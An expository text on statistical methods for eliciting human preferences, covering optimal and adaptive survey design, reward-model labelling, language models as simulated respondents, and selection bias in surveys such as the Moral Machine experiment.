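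A survey needs far fewer responses if most features don't matter. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that when only m of the k features affect people's choices, the squared error can shrink in proportion to m log(k/m)/n instead of k/n. If ten of 1,000 features matter, the numerator falls from 1,000 to about 46, ignoring constants. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which ten matter, but the saving disappears if people's values depend on a great many features.

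## Getting more information from a small sample

The sample sizes above are for a fixed set of questions. A researcher who can afford only 200 respondents can still choose better questions, which can help as much as doubling the sample. An efficient design is a set of questions that makes the standard errors as small as possible for a given number of answers. The researcher can calculate one before the survey starts, or a computer can pick each question based on the answers so far. Researchers have also begun giving the questions to language models, whose answers cost almost nothing.

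### The information matrix

When only one attribute varied, the information in an answer was a single number, p(1 − p)d². With several attributes it is a table of numbers, the information matrix, which has a row and a column for each attribute. The entry for attributes j and k is

Σ p(1 − p) × d_j × d_k

where d_j is the difference between the two patients on attribute j and the sum runs over all answers.

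In the earlier example, patient A would gain ten more years of life and patient B has two more children, so the differences are 10 and −2. With weights of 0.10 per year and 0.30 per child, 60% of people choose A and p(1 − p) is 0.24. One answer therefore contributes 24 to the entry for years, 0.96 to the entry for children, and −4.8 to the entry the two attributes share.

Under the D-criterion, the best design is the one whose matrix has the largest determinant. For two attributes, the determinant is the product of the entries for years and children minus the square of the shared entry. After one question it is 24 × 0.96 − 4.8² = 0, because a single question cannot separate the two weights. Adding one answer to a second question, in which A's lead is only four years, changes the entries to 27.99, 1.951 and −6.785 and raises the determinant to 8.6.

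The combinations of weights that remain plausible given the answers form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. A larger determinant means a smaller ellipse, so D-optimal designs, which maximise the determinant, minimise the ellipse's volume, as Zhao and Jun (2026) explain in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Doubling the number of answers doubles every entry in the matrix, which multiplies a two-attribute determinant by four. The square root of that determinant therefore grows in proportion to the number of answers, and can be used to measure how many extra answers would give the same improvement as a better question.

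| Second question | Choose A | Determinant | Value of each answer, relative to the four-year question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first question | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| A gains 4 more years, B has 2 more children | 45% | 8.6 | 1 |
| Equal years, B has 2 more children | 35% | 22 | 1.6 |
| Equal years, B has 4 more children | 23% | 68 | 2.8 |

A survey that paired the first question with the last one in the table would need about a third as many respondents as one that used the four-year question. The last question splits people least evenly, but its larger difference in children more than makes up for that. When only one attribute differs, a bigger difference adds information until about 92% of people choose the same option. When several attributes differ, the researcher can combine large differences that offset one another, so that people split fairly evenly over a substantial trade-off.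 However, people answer such close choices least consistently.

An efficient design may need few distinct questions. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends a classical theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz, which shows that the design with the largest determinant also minimises the largest prediction error on any question. Such a design needs at most k(k + 1)/2 distinct questions for k attributes, however many the researcher could ask. For the three attributes in the kidney survey, that is at most six of the 28 pairs. The theorem assumes that every question is equally noisy, which is only approximately true of choices between two patients.

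The D-criterion also doesn't prioritize the comparison that matters most for a decision. Separating the two most closely ranked patients in the kidney survey would take about 40 people answering all 28 questions, or 1,120 answers. If everyone has the same weights, about 200 answers to a direct comparison of those two patients would be enough. At the other extreme, the fitted weights imply that 99.6% of people would choose the highest-ranked patient over the lowest-ranked one, so an answer to that question provides less than 2% as much information as an answer to a question that splits people evenly.

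A survey that asks only the most efficient questions can't test the model used to choose them. Freedman and colleagues could check the weighted sum because they asked about every pair. Three well-chosen questions would be enough to estimate three weights, but those weights would fit the answers perfectly even if respondents didn't weigh the attributes that way.

### Designing for weights nobody knows yet

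The same question can be much less informative in one population than in another. Suppose people are asked to choose between patients A and B, and half of one population chooses A, compared with 95% of another. The attribute differences are the same, but p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A, is 0.25 in the first population and 0.0475 in the second. The second population would therefore have to give about five times as many answers for the same precision. Since p depends on the weights, the researcher needs to know the weights to find the best questions for estimating them.

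One way round this is to leave p(1 − p) out of the calculation, which amounts to assuming that every question splits people evenly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) point out in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that several designs for training reward models, including the one by Mukherjee and colleagues, use this shortcut and may not give optimal results. In the kidney survey, for example, the best-placed and worst-placed patients differ on all three attributes, so the shortcut would rate their comparison among the most informative, although almost everyone gives the same answer.

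A pilot survey can supply a rough guess instead. Pilots measure small weights badly, but choosing questions requires much less precision than choosing a sample size, because p(1 − p) changes slowly near an even split. If the pilot suggests a 50–50 split but the true split is 70–30, the question carries 84% of the expected information. Serious losses occur when the pilot underestimates a large weight. Suppose it suggests a weight of 0.10 per year. If the patients don't differ in other ways, the question that looks most informative gives patient A a 24-year lead. If the true weight is 0.20, about 99% of people will choose A, and each answer will carry less than half the information it would with a 12-year lead.

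Bayesian designs guard against this by using a range of possible weights, called a prior, instead of a single guess. For each candidate design, the computer draws several hundred sets of weights from the prior and averages the logarithm of the determinant over them. It then swaps questions in and out until the average stops rising. Suppose the researcher considers weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 per year equally likely. The best lead is then about 20 years instead of 24, which gives 4% less information if the weight is 0.10 and 23% less if it is 0.05, but about 50% more if it is 0.20.

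If a researcher uses a prior only to choose the questions, a bad prior makes the answers less informative but doesn't pull the estimates towards the researcher's guess, provided the model of how people choose is right. The researcher can limit this loss of information by redesigning the survey after the first 50 or 100 people have answered.

### Choosing each question from the answers so far

Adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call active learning, carries out this redesign after every answer or small batch of answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop. The computer presents two cases, records the choice, fits the weights to all the answers so far, and uses those weights to select the next pair. In one study the paper draws on, the cases were kidney patients described by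 weekly working hours, years of life gained, elderly dependents and years on the waiting list.

The benefit of basing each question on earlier answers is easiest to see with a respondent who never makes mistakes. Suppose we want to know how many years of life one child counts for, and the answer is between 0 and 32. The computer first asks whether she would choose a patient with 16 more years or a patient with one more child. If she chooses the patient with more years, a child counts for less than 16 years, and the next question uses eight. Five questions narrow the range to a single year. Choosing the numbers of years at random would take around 60 questions, because most would fall outside the remaining range.

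Real answers are noisy, so the computer keeps a probability for each possible set of weights instead of ruling any out. Suppose it considers two sets equally likely. Both give a year a weight of 0.10, but the first gives a child a weight of 0.3 and the second gives a child 1.0. The computer could ask about 12 more years against two more children. The person has a 65% chance of choosing the years under the first set and a 31% chance under the second. If she does choose the years, the probability of the first set rises from 50% to 0.65/(0.65 + 0.31), or about 68%. The computer would learn very little from a question about 30 years against one child, since she would very probably choose the years under either set. That answer would raise the probability of the first set only to about 52%.

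Selection rules use different measures of how informative a question is. Uncertainty sampling picks the question whose predicted answers are closest to an even split under the current best estimate. A D-optimal rule picks the one that most increases the determinant of the information matrix. Bayesian active learning picks questions on which plausible sets of weights make different predictions, as in the example above, so it avoids questions that every plausible set predicts will split evenly.

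### Savings for reward models

A company training a reward model can easily produce more pairs of responses than it can afford to label. Mukherjee and colleagues choose a fixed schedule of questions in advance, which lets labellers all work at once. In their example of when this helps, only one question in a collection gives any information about a certain feature. Random selection would rarely include that question, while an optimal design would repeat it often. In their experiments on question-answering data, the method ranked answers more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

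Zhao and Jun choose the pair of responses whose confidence interval for the difference between them would have to shrink most before it no longer included zero. They argue that neither the D-criterion nor a rule that picks the widest interval quite fits the problem. An interval from 1 to 5 is wide, but the better response is already clear. It is still unclear when the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.7, even though that interval is narrower.

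They prove that the saving can be very large in an artificial case where each question measures one of k features, one weight has a small value ε, and the rest are 1. Reducing the widest interval needs a number of labels proportional to k/ε², while their rule needs one proportional to k + 1/ε². With 50 features and an ε of 0.1, that is 5,000 labels compared with 150, ignoring constants and logarithms.

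Results on real data were less dramatic. Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's public dataset of pairs of responses compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a final layer of weights, adding labels in batches of 50 and averaging the results over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other selection rules. D-optimal selection did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses, and judged the picks with two other reward models. Their rule generally did better, though some of the confidence intervals included zero improvement.

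Uncertainty sampling failed badly in their simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 nearly tied ones. It kept selecting the nearly tied pairs, which all tested much the same combination of features, so the answers gave little information about anything else.

Finding out which response is better also takes less data than measuring how much better it is. Chatbot training uses the size of the reward gap, so a method that stops once the sign is clear could measure an important gap poorly. Zhao and Jun don't establish how improving the reward model affects the chatbot trained on it. The version of their method with a full statistical guarantee is more expensive because labellers have to answer the chosen questions a second time. The guarantee doesn't hold for their first answers, since those questions were chosen using earlier answers.

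In robotics and other settings where a system acts over many steps, the system must produce behaviours before people can compare them. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) collect batches of these behaviours and use optimal design to choose which pairs to show. They report performance comparable to their basic method with significantly fewer queries.

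Liu and colleagues choose the labeller as well as the question. They give each labeller a reliability score, β, for each type of question, and multiply the reward difference by it in the logit formula. The information in an answer is then β²p(1 − p)d², so when the two answers are almost equally likely, a labeller who is twice as reliable provides about four times as much information. On an easy question the advantage is smaller, and the more reliable labeller can provide less information, because reliable labellers almost all give the same answer.

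The formula assumes that labellers share the same preferences and differ only in how consistently they act on them, so a labeller with unusual values could look unreliable and get fewer questions. That may be acceptable when the task is spotting errors in code, but a survey of moral views would lose some of the disagreement it was supposed to measure.

### When moral preferences defeat active learning

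Keswani and colleagues suspected that active learning relies on conditions that moral preferences often violate. They simulated respondents with known weights on 3 to 15 features, asked each up to 50 questions, and checked how well the fitted weights predicted 1,000 further choices. They compared random questions with uncertainty sampling and a Bayesian method, and averaged the results over 50 simulated respondents in each setting.

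In one set of simulations, the respondent's weights changed partway through the survey, as they might when somebody first thinks seriously about organ allocation. Some simulated respondents simplified their views to a single feature, some began with one feature and added the rest, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method generally recovered and overtook random questioning, within about ten questions in the mildest case. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse.

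For example, if the respondent in the earlier search for the value of a child first indicates that a child counts for less than 16 years and later comes to think it counts for 25, most of the questions so far will have been about the wrong part of the range. Random questions waste more answers at first, but they don't depend on what the respondent used to think.

Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the software had the wrong model of how people decide. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who followed if–then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50 regardless of exact age, while the software assumed a weighted sum of features. With few features, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse. The Bayesian method did only marginally better than random questions when there were many features. The advantage of active learning also shrank when the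 questions left out features that mattered to the respondent, but a few interactions between features did little harm.

The kind of noise mattered more than the amount. When respondents had fixed weights but made errors in comparing patients, the Bayesian method outperformed random questions even at high noise levels. When their weights varied from question to question, neither active method offered much improvement. Comparison errors mostly affect close choices, as in the logit model, and average out over repeated questions, but when the weights vary, the search has no stable set of weights to converge on.

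Researchers who know about these problems beforehand can adapt the method. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding early answers, giving recent ones more weight, or allowing for interactions from the start. They tested only simulated respondents, so it is still unknown how often real people's moral views would make active learning fail. Cautious researchers could mix randomly chosen questions in with the adaptive ones, to check at least whether the fitted weights predict answers to questions the algorithm did not select.

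### Language models as respondents

Language models may be able to provide extra answers because they have learned from a lot of human writing about what people want. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, 2026) tested this with choices between imagined lives. They wrote 28 life stories of three to five paragraphs, covering work, family, hobbies and death, and randomly varied the person's income, age at death, period of birth, hardship at work and good health. Each question presented two stories and asked which life the respondent would prefer for themselves.

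The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online survey platform, and weighted the answers to match the US adult population on age, gender, race, education and income. The final sample had 2,907 people, who made 29,748 choices. The researchers then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and told it to answer as an adult American. In one version it answered immediately, and in the other it reasoned first. The human results were unpublished, so the model could not simply have repeated them.

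GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices better than other people did. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The model's correlation with a person's choice was 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned, equivalent to about 66% and 68% agreement. When people saw a pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time.

Much of the model's advantage comes from its answers being less noisy. Another person's answer reflects that person's unusual tastes and lapses of attention, while GPT-5.4 seems to answer fairly consistently as a typical American would. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for noise, the model identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned. Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

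The model was less reliable on trade-offs, which choice experiments are designed to measure. Its immediate answers implied a value of longer life, relative to income, that was 44% higher than people's, though the difference could have been due to chance. With reasoning, the value was 126% higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The version with reasoning predicted individual choices better but estimated this trade-off less accurately, so a high rate of agreement does not guarantee accurate weights. The order of the stories also affected the model's immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

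Smaller models failed more clearly. GPT-4o mini undervalued longer life relative to income by 72% (standard error 5 percentage points), and GPT-4.1 mini by 51% (standard error 8 points). Yet both correlated with individual people's choices at about 0.26 or 0.27, higher than the 0.22 between two people. A researcher who checked only whether the model predicted choices better than another person would have accepted badly wrong weights.

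GPT-5.4 also could not reliably imitate particular people. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added answers to eight questions about attitudes to risk, money, long life and the like. These details changed the model's choices but did not meaningfully improve its predictions overall. With all the details, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for immediate answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones. The results give little reason to expect a model can stand in for a group the survey failed to reach.

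### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Adding 10,000 simulated answers to 500 human ones and treating them all alike can bias an estimate while making it look more precise. For a choice that splits people evenly, the reported standard error would fall from 2.2 percentage points to 0.5. But if the model chooses one option five points more often than people do, the combined estimate will be off by about 4.8 points, nearly ten times its reported standard error. Asking the model more questions, like questioning one respondent repeatedly, reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't show how far they differ from those of the population.

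Prediction-powered inference uses the human answers to measure and remove the model's error. Suppose the researcher wants to know how often people favour the patient with more years to gain, averaged over a very large set of pairs. The model answers every pair, and 500 people each answer one pair picked at random. For each of those 500 pairs, the researcher subtracts the model's answer from the human answer, then adds the average difference to the model's average over the whole set. If the model favours longer life five points too often, the average difference will be about −5 points and will cancel the error.

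How much this helps depends on how often the model and the people agree. Suppose human answers split evenly and the model matches 80% of them, with errors equally common in both directions. If choosing the patient with more years counts as 1 and choosing the other counts as 0, the human answer minus the model's is 0 in 80% of cases, 1 in 10% and −1 in 10%. This difference has a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the human answers alone. With unlimited model answers, the model's average adds no sampling error, so 500 people give an estimate as precise as 625 people (500 × 0.25/0.20) would without the model.

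The researcher can do better by relying on the model only partly, multiplying its answers by a factor λ throughout the calculation. The variance becomes

0.25 − 2 × 0.15λ + 0.25λ²

where 0.15 is the covariance between human and simulated answers. It is smallest at λ = 0.6, where it equals 0.16, and 500 people then do the work of about 781. More generally, the best possible correction multiplies the effective number of people by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between human and simulated answers. Here r is 0.6.

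Abdel Haq and colleagues measured much lower agreement. With a correlation of 0.36, an optimally tuned correction would make 500 people's answers as informative as those of about 570. Without tuning, the correction would make them only as informative as those of about 390, because it helps only if the model matches more than 75% of evenly split answers. A better model would not help much on that survey. The researchers estimate that even if GPT-5.4 had always identified the majority's preference, the correlation would have been only about 0.39, because people differ from one another and from their own earlier answers. At that correlation, 500 people's answers would be as informative as those of about 590.

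These gains also apply only to averages over many questions. On a single question, a model that knows nothing about the respondents gives nearly the same answer for all of them, so it cannot explain why some choose A and others B. The correction removes the model's error only for the population that the 500 people represent.

Abdel Haq and colleagues also propose using language models for cheap pilot studies, to estimate likely effects and decide which attributes to vary. Mistakes are less dangerous in a pilot, because people's answers still determine the final weights. Suppose a model overestimates the weight on years by 126%, as GPT-5.4 did when valuing longer life. A researcher who relied on that estimate would ask about a lead of roughly 11 years when 24 would be best, and the survey would need about twice as many answers.

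## Whose answers the sample contains

Better questions and more answers shrink the standard error, but if people who answer surveys have different preferences from people who don't, the estimate will converge to the wrong value.

Before judging whether a sample is representative, a researcher has to decide whose preferences it should describe. Those people are the target population. A sample represents them on a given question if the people who answered have, on average, the same preferences as the whole population. This can vary by question. For example, a sample with too many childless people might give an accurate weight for years of life gained but a misleading one for dependent children. Selection bias is the error caused by differences in preferences between the people who answer and the target population.

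Suppose a country wants to know what share of adults would give a kidney to patient A instead of patient B, and asks them online. Eighty percent of adults have internet access, and half of them would choose A. Only 30% of the other adults would, so the true figure is 46%. The survey would give 50% even if everyone online answered. Now suppose 6% of the online adults who favour A take part, compared with 4% of those who favour B. The survey will report 60%. Of the 14-point error, 4 points come from excluding adults without internet access and 10 from the difference in participation rates.

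The researcher can reduce the four-point error by sending paper questionnaires, and the ten-point error by using reminders or payment. Neither fix helps if the survey has the wrong target population. If the allocation rule ought to follow the preferences of patients waiting for a kidney, a perfect survey of all adults still gives the wrong answer, and no statistical test will detect the mistake.

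### Choosing the target population

Patients on the waiting list have an obvious claim to decide a kidney rule, because their lives depend on it and they know what dialysis is like. But they have a personal stake in each attribute. A 70-year-old patient would lose from a rule that favours 30-year-olds, so a survey of patients would partly reflect their ages. Citizens are more impartial, since most of them don't know whether they will ever need a kidney. They also supply the organs and often pay for the operations. Doctors would use the rule and know how heavy drinking affects a transplant, which is a good reason to ask them about medical facts but a weaker reason to give their moral views extra influence.

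Carroll and colleagues make the case for surveying a chatbot's users. They argue that voluntary ethics frameworks have had little effect on design because companies have no commercial reason to follow them. Companies do have a commercial reason to follow customers' preferences, which affect whether people use the product. However, 47% of the participants in their choice experiment fell into a group that showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. The researchers take this as support for regulation, since these users' preferences would give a company little guidance.

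A chatbot also affects people who never use it, such as a student whose teacher marks essays with it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, therefore start from everyone an AI system will affect. They recognise that developers usually cannot ask all these people, and suggest selecting a representative group, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to somebody they trust. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them.

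A country's citizens are more practical to survey than the people a chatbot affects, because researchers can draw a random sample of citizens from government lists, and there is no comparable list of the people affected. Governments also have the authority to make rules that bind both users and non-users. But a global chatbot's users live in many countries and don't share one electorate.

The choice of whom to survey can reverse a result. Suppose 30% of adults use a chatbot, and 70% of users but only 40% of other adults want it to help write anonymous complaints about named people. A survey of users would find 70% in favour, while a survey of all adults would find 49%. The best group to survey probably depends on the decision. Users have the strongest claim to decide questions that mostly affect them, such as how long answers should be, and a much weaker claim to decide what the chatbot may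 do to other people.

### Why two million answers can be worth 400

A cook can judge a pot of soup from one spoonful, whatever the size of the pot, if the soup is well stirred. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses this comparison to explain why random samples work. In a simple random sample, everybody in the population has the same chance of selection, so their preferences cannot affect whether they end up in it. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, that protection disappears. Meng gives an exact formula for the resulting error in an average:

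error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of the preference across the population, and ρ is the correlation between answering and having the preference.

To derive the formula, we give everyone in the population a 1 if they answered and a 0 if they didn't. The sample average differs from the population average by the covariance between this number and the preference, divided by f, the share of people who answered. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the 1-or-0 number is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing the covariance by f gives the formula. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, as long as people report their preferences accurately.

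Suppose two million people out of 200 million volunteer for a survey, and the population is evenly divided between patients A and B. Then f is 0.01 and σ is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, and the survey's estimate of support for A will be 52.5%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.035 points for two million answers, so the estimate is about 70 standard errors from the true value.

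The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would give an equally accurate estimate. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting that equal to the error above gives approximately

m = (f / (1 − f)) / ρ²

which is 0.0101/0.000025, or about 400 people.

If 1% of an evenly divided population answers, the correlation between answering and favouring A is only about 0.1 even when every volunteer favours A. A correlation of 0.005 is therefore less negligible than it sounds. At the same participation rate, it means that 1.05% of the people who favour A answered, compared with 0.95% of those who favour B. The next table keeps this ratio and changes only the number of volunteers.

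| Volunteers out of 200 million | Correlation | Reported standard error, in points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.00007 | 2.5 | about 200 |
| 20,000 | 0.0005 | 0.35 | about 390 |
| 2 million | 0.005 | 0.035 | about 400 |
| 100 million | 0.05 | 0.005 | about 400 |

Extra volunteers reduce the random error but not the 2.5-point error from selection. Beyond a few thousand answers, almost all the remaining error comes from selection, and recruiting more people mainly makes the researcher more confident in the wrong figure.

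Meng's evidence comes from the 2016 US presidential election, in which researchers could compare survey answers with the actual vote. Using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of American voters, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400. On average, the more voters a state had, the further its result fell outside the survey's confidence interval.

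A researcher cannot estimate the correlation from the sample alone, because everyone in it answered. Election pollsters can calculate it once the votes are counted and use it to judge the next survey. A choice experiment about values may never get such a check, because nobody holds elections on the questions it asks, such as how many years of life a child counts for.

A researcher can still work out how strong the selection would have to be to change a conclusion. If people who favour A are k times as likely to answer as people who favour B, the log-odds of choosing A in the sample rise by the natural logarithm of k, whatever the sample size. If they are 10% more likely to answer, the log-odds rise by about 0.1, which would make a weight of zero look like one of the small preferences that took thousands of answers to detect.

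In the kidney survey, the weight on age was about 2.4. If the population were indifferent to age overall, people who favoured younger patients would have had to be 11 times as likely to take part to produce that weight. The order of the two most closely ranked patients is much less secure. The young heavy drinker scored about 0.4 higher than the old light drinker, a difference that could arise if people who put the young heavy drinker first were 1.5 times as likely to take part. A sample with too few older people could easily have that imbalance if older people are less willing to make that choice.

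### Correcting the sample with survey weights

Researchers often know how their respondents differ from the population in sex, age or income. They can correct for this with survey weights, which count some people's answers more than others' and are unrelated to the weights on attributes. Suppose 80% of respondents are men, but only half the population is male. Each man gets a survey weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each woman gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If 60% of the men and 50% of the women choose patient A, the share choosing A is 58% before weighting and 55% after.

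The weighted figure is noisier, because half of it now depends on 200 women. If single answers have a variance of σ², the weighted average has a variance of

0.25σ²/800 + 0.25σ²/200 = σ²/640

so the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 640. The same number comes from squaring the sum of the survey weights and dividing by the sum of their squares, which is a convenient calculation when there are many groups. The standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points, usually a small price for removing a three-point error.

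Weighting removes the error only if, within each group, the people who answered have the same preferences, on average, as the people who didn't. If the 200 women are typical of all women, 55% is a good estimate. But suppose 65% of all women would choose A, and the survey happened to attract more of those who favour B. The true figure is then 62.5%, assuming the men are typical. The raw estimate was 4.5 points too low, and the weighted one is 7.5 points too low, because weighting gave more influence to the least typical respondents.

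Adding more characteristics makes the assumption more plausible. If women who answer an online survey differ from other women mainly in being younger and better educated, the researcher can compare them with women of the same age and education. Poststratification does this by dividing the population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 39 with a degree, and weighting the average answer in each cell by the cell's share of the population. But the number of cells grows quickly with each added characteristic. With 300 cells and 1,000 respondents, the average cell has about three respondents and some have none.

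Multilevel regression with poststratification can estimate the preferences of demographic groups with few respondents. Researchers first use everyone's answers to fit a model that predicts preferences from characteristics such as age, sex and education. The estimate for each group combines the model's prediction with the group's own answers, which get more weight when there are more of them. Researchers then average the group estimates, weighting each by the group's census count.

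Suppose the model predicts that 55% of people in a cell will choose A, and true cell averages typically differ from such predictions by five points. If all four respondents in the cell choose A, simple poststratification would estimate 100% for the cell. A single answer has a variance of about 2,500 squared percentage points, so the average of four has a variance of about 625, while the variance of true cell averages around the predictions is 25. The best weighted average of the prediction and the four answers gives the answers a weight of 25/(25 + 625), or about 4%, which puts the estimate at just under 57%. With 100 respondents in the cell, their answers would get half the weight.

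This makes much finer cells usable, but it can't correct for a characteristic that the researcher didn't measure or that has no population counts. For example, enjoying moral puzzles may have more to do with who fills in a survey about kidney patients than age, sex or education does, but the census doesn't record it.

### The Moral Machine's volunteers

The Moral Machine, the best-known attempt to survey the world's moral preferences for machines, had all of these problems on a very large scale. The website shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

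None of these people were randomly sampled. Awad and Dsouza write in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they launched the site on 23 June 2016 as a companion to a paper published that day. The site was in English at first, and nine other languages followed between November 2016 and March 2017. After 13 dilemmas, visitors saw a summary of their choices next to everyone else's and could share it on social networks, so participants brought in people they knew. About 70% of participants were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

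Awad and colleagues justify this approach by arguing that it would be close to impossible to test nine factors on representative samples in hundreds of countries. The factors, which include age, sex, fitness, social status, the number of lives and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, give about 26 million possible dilemmas. Representative surveys would be expensive, but they need far fewer answers than the number of dilemmas suggests. Assele and colleagues propose a rule of 150 answers per weight. By that rule, estimating nine average effects takes 1,350 answers, or about 100 people answering 13 questions each. Weak effects and interactions would need a larger survey, but a few hundred randomly chosen people per country could have been enough to measure the main preferences.

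Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In dilemmas between younger and older people, the probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher, a split of about 75 to 25, with a reported standard error of 0.0008. If people who would spare the young were only 10% more likely to take part, the true difference would be about 0.45, more than 40 standard errors from the estimate.

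The direction of the preference for sparing the young is much more certain than its size. If the population were evenly divided, people who favoured the young would have had to be about three times as likely to answer as those who didn't to produce a 75–25 split. The preference for letting the car stay on course was only 0.06, or a 53–47 split, which an evenly divided population could produce if people who favoured staying on course were 1.13 times as likely to answer. These calculations treat every decision as if a different person had made it. Visitors made about 17 decisions each on average, and some made many more, but results were similar when Awad and colleagues used only each visitor's first complete session.

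To check the effect of an unbalanced sample, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American visitors who had completed an optional survey about themselves. They divided these visitors into 300 cells by six age groups, two sexes, five income levels and five levels of education, and matched the cells to census data. Twenty cells, representing just under 4% of the American population, had no visitors, so the analysis excluded them. Reweighting made little difference to any preference except the one for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The five strongest preferences stayed in the same order.

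The small change is unsurprising, because weighting changes an estimate only to the extent that the groups differ. If men and women differed by ten points on some preference, going from 70% men to 50% would shift the average by just two points. Awad and colleagues found that none of the six personal characteristics they examined, including political and religious views, reversed the direction of any preference. The check therefore suggests that an excess of young, educated men did not create the main results. It does much less to rule out differences between visitors and other people of the same age, sex, income and education. It assumes there are none, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. They also applied the check to only one country.

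Countries with similar cultures gave similar answers, which is a further argument for the data. The more a country differed from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in many countries, the more its visitors' choices differed from those of American visitors, with a correlation of 0.49. Random clicking would not produce this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if volunteers in every country differed from their compatriots in the same way. For example, if every country's sample favoured the young by ten points more than its population does, comparisons between countries would still be correct even though each country's own figure was wrong.

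The worldwide averages also depend on how much each country counts. The published results weight each country by the number of decisions its visitors made. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. Weighting countries equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while weighting them by population would give China and India far more than most others. Awad and colleagues consider each option both justifiable and open to criticism. The choice matters because the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a largely Latin American group.

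Awad and colleagues also suggest treating their visitors as the population of interest, since technology enthusiasts are likely to be the first to use self-driving cars. This defines the target population by who took part. It also leaves out many of the people these cars might hit, even though one of the nine factors tested was whether to spare passengers or pedestrians.

### What the critics disputed

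Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled their letter to *Nature* *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. They may be closer to Awad and colleagues on this point than the title suggests, because Awad and colleagues had written that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, partly because the sample might not be representative. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) goes further and disputes the premise that public preferences should determine how driverless cars behave.

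Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that visitors appeared to want lives treated unequally because they had to choose one group or the other. In Bigman and Gray's own survey, people could also answer that cars should treat both groups equally, and about 80% did so when the groups were children and elderly people.

Awad and colleagues point out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options in that survey contained the word "kill" and the equal-treatment option didn't. When Bigman and Gray used less favourable wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The reply also presents unpublished data from 585,531 visitors, who set a slider for each factor and could leave it in the middle to value both groups equally. Most still favoured humans,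 larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. But the most common slider position for social status was the middle, although the same people's choices had favoured executives over homeless people.

The slider settings are good evidence that forced choices alone did not produce the preference for the young. But each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier answers, which may have influenced where people left it. The settings also came from the same volunteers, so they can't show whether other people would agree. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and either difference could explain part of the disagreement.

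### Who supplies preferences for language models

Developers of language models have mostly recruited people through commercial platforms. Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, the freelance marketplace Upwork, and the contractors Scale AI and Lionbridge among the sources in published work, and call for more discussion of how researchers choose the people who give feedback. Samples recruited this way contain only people willing to do such tasks for the pay offered. This may not matter much when they judge whether a summary is accurate, but it matters more when they judge how a chatbot should discuss abortion or when it should refuse a request.

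Paying by the task also lets a few people supply much of the data. If ten of 100 labellers provide half of all the comparisons, the formula for survey weights gives an effective sample of 36 people. A company can correct this by giving each labeller equal influence, but only if it records who labelled what.

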